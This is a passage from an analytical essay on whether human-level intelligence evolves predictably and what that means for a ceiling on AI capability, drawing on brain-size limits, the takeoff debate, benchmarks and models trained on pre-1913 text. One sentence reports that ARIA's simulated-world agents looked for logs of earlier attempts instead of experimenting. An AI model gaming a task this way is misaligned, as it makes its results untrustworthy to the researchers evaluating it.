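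Unlike the first animals, or even the first hominins, language models started with thousands of years of cumulative culture already written down, including language, mathematics and explanations of how to think through a problem. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. All of it came, directly or indirectly, from humans, the only species known to have developed technology. Learning what others have worked out is easier than working it out for the first time, so the fact that a student can learn calculus in a year doesn't show that anyone could have invented it that quickly.

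This is a serious confound because the models skipped the step in dispute. Critics such as Powell accept that evolution can produce clever animals but doubt that it often produces cumulative culture. A model that starts with the results of cumulative culture can't show how hard it is for such culture to get started.

A defender of the thesis could answer that reinforcement learning lets models improve by practice, beyond what they have read. That is true, so the models are not just copying. But the practice starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and people, or AI systems that people built, design the tasks and rewards. The improvement is good evidence that intelligence can go further once it has human culture to build on, but not that animals without such a culture will usually develop one.

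Our success in training AI models on our own writing gives us little evidence about how often technological species evolve, and failure would have given us little too. Such a species might eventually evolve on most planets with animals, or on only one in a million. In either case, the planets where one did evolve would have inhabitants with libraries, computers and reasons to build AI, and their engineers would probably find it about equally easy to train a model on their own writing.

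AI's progress may still favour the thesis slightly. Today's models gained a broad range of abilities largely from more data, more computation and better training methods, without engineers designing a separate part for each ability. That makes it less likely that general intelligence needs an intricate design that a blind search would almost never find. It also fits the finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But this evidence concerns only whether brains can work this way. To evolve such a brain, a lineage must also be able to feed it and benefit from it.

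A fairer test would leave out the human text. Researchers could let simple simulated animals compete for food in an artificial world, reward only survival and reproduction, and see how often the animals developed language and tools that kept improving. If this happened in most runs, and in worlds not designed to encourage it, it would be much better evidence for the inevitability thesis than anything a language model can do. But the experiment would need far more computation if the worlds had to be nearly as rich as Earth. Shulman and Bostrom ran into the same problem in 2012.

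## What each reading predicts about a ceiling on AI capability

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that a system does not exceed, even with further optimization. Optimization means repeatedly changing something and keeping the changes that score better, whether the score is the number of surviving offspring or of correct answers. It can stop working for several unrelated reasons, so the way human-level intelligence evolved does not by itself establish where AI's ceiling is. It takes more argument to conclude that AI will get stuck below human level because human-level intelligence was a lucky find, or that AI will reach that level and stop because it was the end of a trend.

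### Three kinds of ceiling

- The search may find no path upward. Better designs exist, but every small change to the current one makes it worse, so a process that works by small changes stays where it is.
- The physical medium may run out. A brain or a chip needs energy, gives off heat and takes time to send signals from one part to another, and a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis.
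- The training signal may hold nothing more to learn. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't improve, because no amount of practice will give it a better score.

The evolutionary record is mainly evidence about the search. Complex cognition evolved in several lineages, so small changes can lead from simple nervous systems to cognition at the level of a crow or an ape. One lineage went on to develop technology, so at least one path leads further. The dispute about inevitability is largely about how hard that path is to find.

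The evolutionary record is a poor guide to the physical limits of AI, because chips are not made of neurons. But it proves that a human mind can run on about 15 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible even on very little power.

Natural selection also has a training signal, the number of surviving offspring. If a lineage of crows stays equally clever for ten million years, there may be no evolutionary path to greater intelligence, or cleverer crows may not leave more chicks than others. Only the first explanation would point to an obstacle for engineers building AI.

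Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some animal minds might not extend to human level, just as chess programs beat people at chess but use methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. They accept that AI engineers could reach dead ends too.

For language models, the training signal looks like the most worrying of the three because they begin by learning to predict human writing, but this need not limit them to the writers' level. Suppose five people each answer a two-choice question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer will be right about 84% of the time, so a model that learns the most common answer will do better than any of them. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist only had to read the instruments to fill in a table of experimental results, but a model predicting that table would have to work out how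 the experiment went.

### Two sets of predictions

If human-level intelligence is a predictable endpoint that many routes reach without extraordinary luck, systems that engineers optimize hard on varied tasks should reach it by general-purpose methods alone. The tasks have to be varied because a system can master a single task by a method that is useless for anything else.

If human-level intelligence evolved by luck, and every other lineage lacked some rare ingredient such as language or the start of cumulative culture, then optimization alone should produce AI that is something like a clever animal or a narrow expert. Progress should then stall until somebody supplies the missing ingredient.

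Both predictions assume that engineers search in roughly the way evolution did, which is doubtful. Language models are also a weak test of the predictions, because they receive human culture from the start, as the previous section explained, and so both readings allow them to reach human level. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters, starting from the view that the two readings are equally likely. If a model trained on human text has an 80% chance of reaching human level on the first reading and 70% on the second, its success raises the probability of the first reading only from 50% to about 53%. For a system that learns without human data, the chances might be 50% and 5%. Success would then raise the probability to about 91%, and failure would lower it to about 34%.

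### How close are human brains to their limits?

Neither view implies a ceiling on AI at human level. The inevitability thesis implies only that evolution can be expected to get as far as technology, which leaves open whether minds can go further. On the lucky-find view, the ingredient for human-level intelligence is rare, but there is no limit implied on what a system can do once it has that ingredient.

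In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) considered how large a primate brain could usefully become. The main obstacle he found was wiring. If each of *U* units connects to every other, the number of connections is *U*(*U* − 1), so 100 units need 9,900 connections and 200 units need 39,800. Brains avoid most of this wiring by grouping neurons into modules. Hofman estimated that each module in the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps.

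Wiring still takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. White matter, which consists of long-distance connections, makes up about 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman's equations predict about half for a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres (cc). Longer connections also delay signals. Beyond about 3,500 cc, or 2.6 times the present human average, the growing cortex would start to squeeze the rest of the brain, and he thinks processing capacity would peak there. At about 8,750 cc, the cortex would fill the entire brain.

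Hofman also reports a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, in which the best brain size is about twice the present human one. They put the human brain's performance 20 to 30% below the optimum, so a larger brain of the same type could do about 25 to 43% better than ours, which is not a vast improvement.

These figures are rough because Hofman extended a trend among monkeys, apes and humans far beyond the largest brain in his data, and assumed that the basic design stayed the same. The largest sperm whale brains slightly exceed his absolute maximum for a primate. The limits therefore apply to one brain design, and other kinds of brain, let alone computers, may have quite different limits.

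Hofman doubts that heat, energy or the width of the pelvis sets the limit on brain size. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and he cites an estimate that heat and energy alone would not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size. Human brains seem to have stopped growing well before any of these physical limits, more likely because the disadvantages described earlier came to outweigh the benefits.

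The average volume of the human brain may even have shrunk by about 10% over the last 10,000 years, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*. If that is right, people developed writing, engines and radio telescopes while their brains shrank, so brain size is a poor measure of how far a species' technology can go.

AI hardware also has limits, but there is no reason for them to coincide with human ability. The fastest nerve fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the human cortex. In one millisecond, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km. A computer can therefore be much larger than a brain before signal delays become as serious, and its size isn't limited by a skull.

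### The first species over the threshold

Bostrom gives another reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that we filled that role because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it.

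This reasoning is similar to the random walk used earlier to explain passive trends. When a lineage that moves one unit at a time first meets a threshold of 10, it is at exactly 10, even if the scale goes up to 1,000. If evolution also proceeds in small steps, the first species able to start a civilization should be only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to do so.

Technology then developed faster than brains could grow. The last 10,000 years contain only about 400 human generations, so even if brains had grown at the average hominin rate, they would have gained less than 4 cc.

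Bostrom's argument is strongest if intelligence was the last requirement for technology to be met. A lineage of dolphins could in principle become far cleverer than people before it evolved hands, and would then have much more than the minimum intelligence when it began to build technology. This is less of a problem in our case, because hominins had hands long before they had large brains. But *Homo sapiens* existed for about 300,000 years before it built radio telescopes, so the last requirement may have been a larger population or a better store of knowledge. "Stupidest possible" is therefore too strong, though there is no good reason to think that the first technological species is the cleverest possible one.

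### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the speed of the hominin change

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes how people use the speed of the hominin change to argue that AI could improve just as abruptly.

Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He saw no sign that each improvement in the hominin mind took much more selection than the last, yet the later ones brought far greater power over the world. If he is right, the returns to further optimization do not fall off near human level, and an AI that could improve itself might quickly surpass us. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier debate on this question, in 2008, in which Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

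The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered the evolutionary argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he writes that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or the accumulation of culture. A few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but evolution would not favor such changes until they improved survival or reproduction. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, so they should find such changes earlier, and systems well below human level should already be valuable. Christiano therefore expects rapid progress without a sudden jump.

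A comment in the same discussion attributes the difference to what the process optimizes for, rather than how skilfully it does so. Evolution favours whatever increases fitness immediately, while people can aim for usefulness. This defence of Christiano works only if evolution neglected some simple changes. If no simple change would have made chimpanzees much more useful, hominins must have crossed a real threshold, and AI might have to cross one too. Developers can also neglect simple changes, since they mostly reward what they know how to measure. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay directly online in 2021.

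Both could be partly right. In the earlier model of cumulative culture, a small improvement in how much each generation retains raises the final level of skill many times over, so technology can rise abruptly without any jump in the brain. Computers can make perfect copies of what they have learned. With 100% retention, skill in the model never levels off, and each generation adds as much as the one before. In practice, progress could still slow down, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

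So far, AI has passed through useful intermediate stages, as Christiano expected. Language models were writing software and answering customers' questions years before they helped prove famous theorems. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose main concern is what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help. Christiano also predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. That prediction is still untested, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and the world economy is growing far more slowly.

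Neither of them takes the hominin record as evidence of a ceiling at human level. They disagree about how quickly AI would pass it.

### Recent results

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of expert questions from many disciplines, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. That rise took less than two years, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement because the newer model could use tools.

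The Remote Labor Index (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best AI scored 2.5% in October 2025. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, again according to Anthropic. That is still less than half, but it doesn't look like a stall near animal-like or narrow skill.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has come close to the maximum score on two other tests. The newsletter Latent Space reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, as saying that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.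 Unfamiliar games are useful evidence because a system that could only repeat what people had written should do badly at them. But with scores this close to 100%, neither test can measure much further progress.

AI has also gone beyond what people already knew, so existing human knowledge is not a ceiling, at least in mathematics. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that in May 2026 AI refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than trying every possibility, though he added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that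 mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

The models did less well at Epoch AI's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its research and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

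The shortfall may be partly due to the training signal. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program thousands of times a day, but judging whether a research report picked out the right finding takes an expert. Models are easier to train on work that is easy to check. If that is the cause, the shortfall should shrink as developers find better ways to grade such reports, and it would tell us little about whether general intelligence is hard to find. But we might also see Epoch AI's result if the models lacked some further ingredient of good judgement, and we can't tell which explanation is right from six models tested at one moment.

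### Learning without human examples

AI first achieved clear results without human examples in games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from human games. AlphaZero then used the same approach for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the leading program in each. Human play was therefore not a ceiling in these games, and the programs didn't need it as a starting point.

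However, programmers supplied the rules, and every game ended with a clear result. AlphaZero could also only play those games. Both readings predict that optimization can produce a superhuman specialist, so AlphaZero's success hardly favours one over the other.

Newer systems handle a wider range of tasks but start from language models. For *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles and try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model got better at mathematics and programming without using any human-written problems in that stage of training. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is closer to evolution. It makes altered copies of a program that writes software, tests them and keeps a varied archive of them to copy and alter again. The program's score on a test of repairing software rose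 from 20% to 50%, while the language model inside it stayed the same. Both experiments show that practice can improve a system without new human examples, but both systems began with the results of human culture.

Researchers can also hide the answers instead of removing the text. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts AI agents into simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover by experiment. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Even an agent that discovered the rules by experiment would have learned how to do science from human writing.

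A model trained only on simulated planets had the opposite problem. 张 describes how Mullainathan and colleagues trained it on the orbits of many virtual solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but produced a different and wrong law of gravity for each system. This fits the prediction that optimization without a special ingredient yields narrow skill. But the model was trained on only one kind of task, so this is not a fair test of what varied tasks would produce.

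### A model that has read nothing after 1911

The DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis proposed a stricter test in February 2026 (*The Asia Business Daily's DeepMind CEO*). He suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence.

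Several groups have since trained models on old texts.

| Model | Text it learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | Before 1900 | Occasional hints of later physics, mostly failure |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | Reasonable understanding of language |
| talkie | Before 1931 | Very simple programs, with some knowledge of later events |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a model called Machina Mirabilis. 张 reports that Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually imitated the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were connected. It failed even when Hla supplied the thought experiment about a person in a lift, which Einstein had come up with himself and which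 helped lead him to general relativity.

TypewriterLM is closest to Hassabis's date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 900 years to read that much. Such a model therefore depends on human writing far more than Einstein did.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens. They showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of the same type improved slowly as they got larger. The researchers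 also trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text. The modern model scored higher on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War reached the model because some documents had wrong dates or introductions written later. Levine and his co-authors also used modern Claude models to help train it to hold a conversation, which may have passed on modern habits.

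The failures are weak evidence of a ceiling because the models were small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, one 25,000th as many as Grok 4. Levine and his co-authors think there is enough historical text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which nobody would have expected to discover general relativity. A larger model would need to learn more from each page, or from something other than text. It would also need German text, since Einstein published in German and talkie's texts are mainly English.

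Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that more of the same training would not be enough. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction infers rules from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He argues that general relativity needed abduction because there were too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. He suggests that models need realistic simulations of the physical world in which to try out ideas. Einstein's work is a good example, but one example can't prove that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction. The mathematical results since January 2026 don't refute Zahavy, because he accepted that models could prove theorems from given assumptions.

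If a model passed the test, that would be strong evidence that AI can go beyond its training text in physics as well as in mathematics. But the model would be building on human work. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. So the model's success, like that of other models trained on human writing, would give us almost no evidence of how easily cumulative culture evolves.

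| Test | If intelligence is a predictable endpoint | If it was a lucky find | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text followed by practice on varied tasks | Human level and beyond | The same, since human text may supply the ingredient | At or above human level on many tests, below it in some real work |
| Self-play in a game with fixed rules | Superhuman specialist | Superhuman specialist | Superhuman specialist |
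| Self-set tasks, starting from a language model | Continued improvement | Continued improvement while human knowledge helps | Improvement in mathematics and programming |
| Human text up to 1911 | New theories, given enough data and computation | The same, if human text is enough | Small models with similar cut-off dates mostly failed |
| Varied simulated worlds with no human data | Language and improving tools in many runs | Animal-like or narrow skill in nearly all runs | No decisive test |
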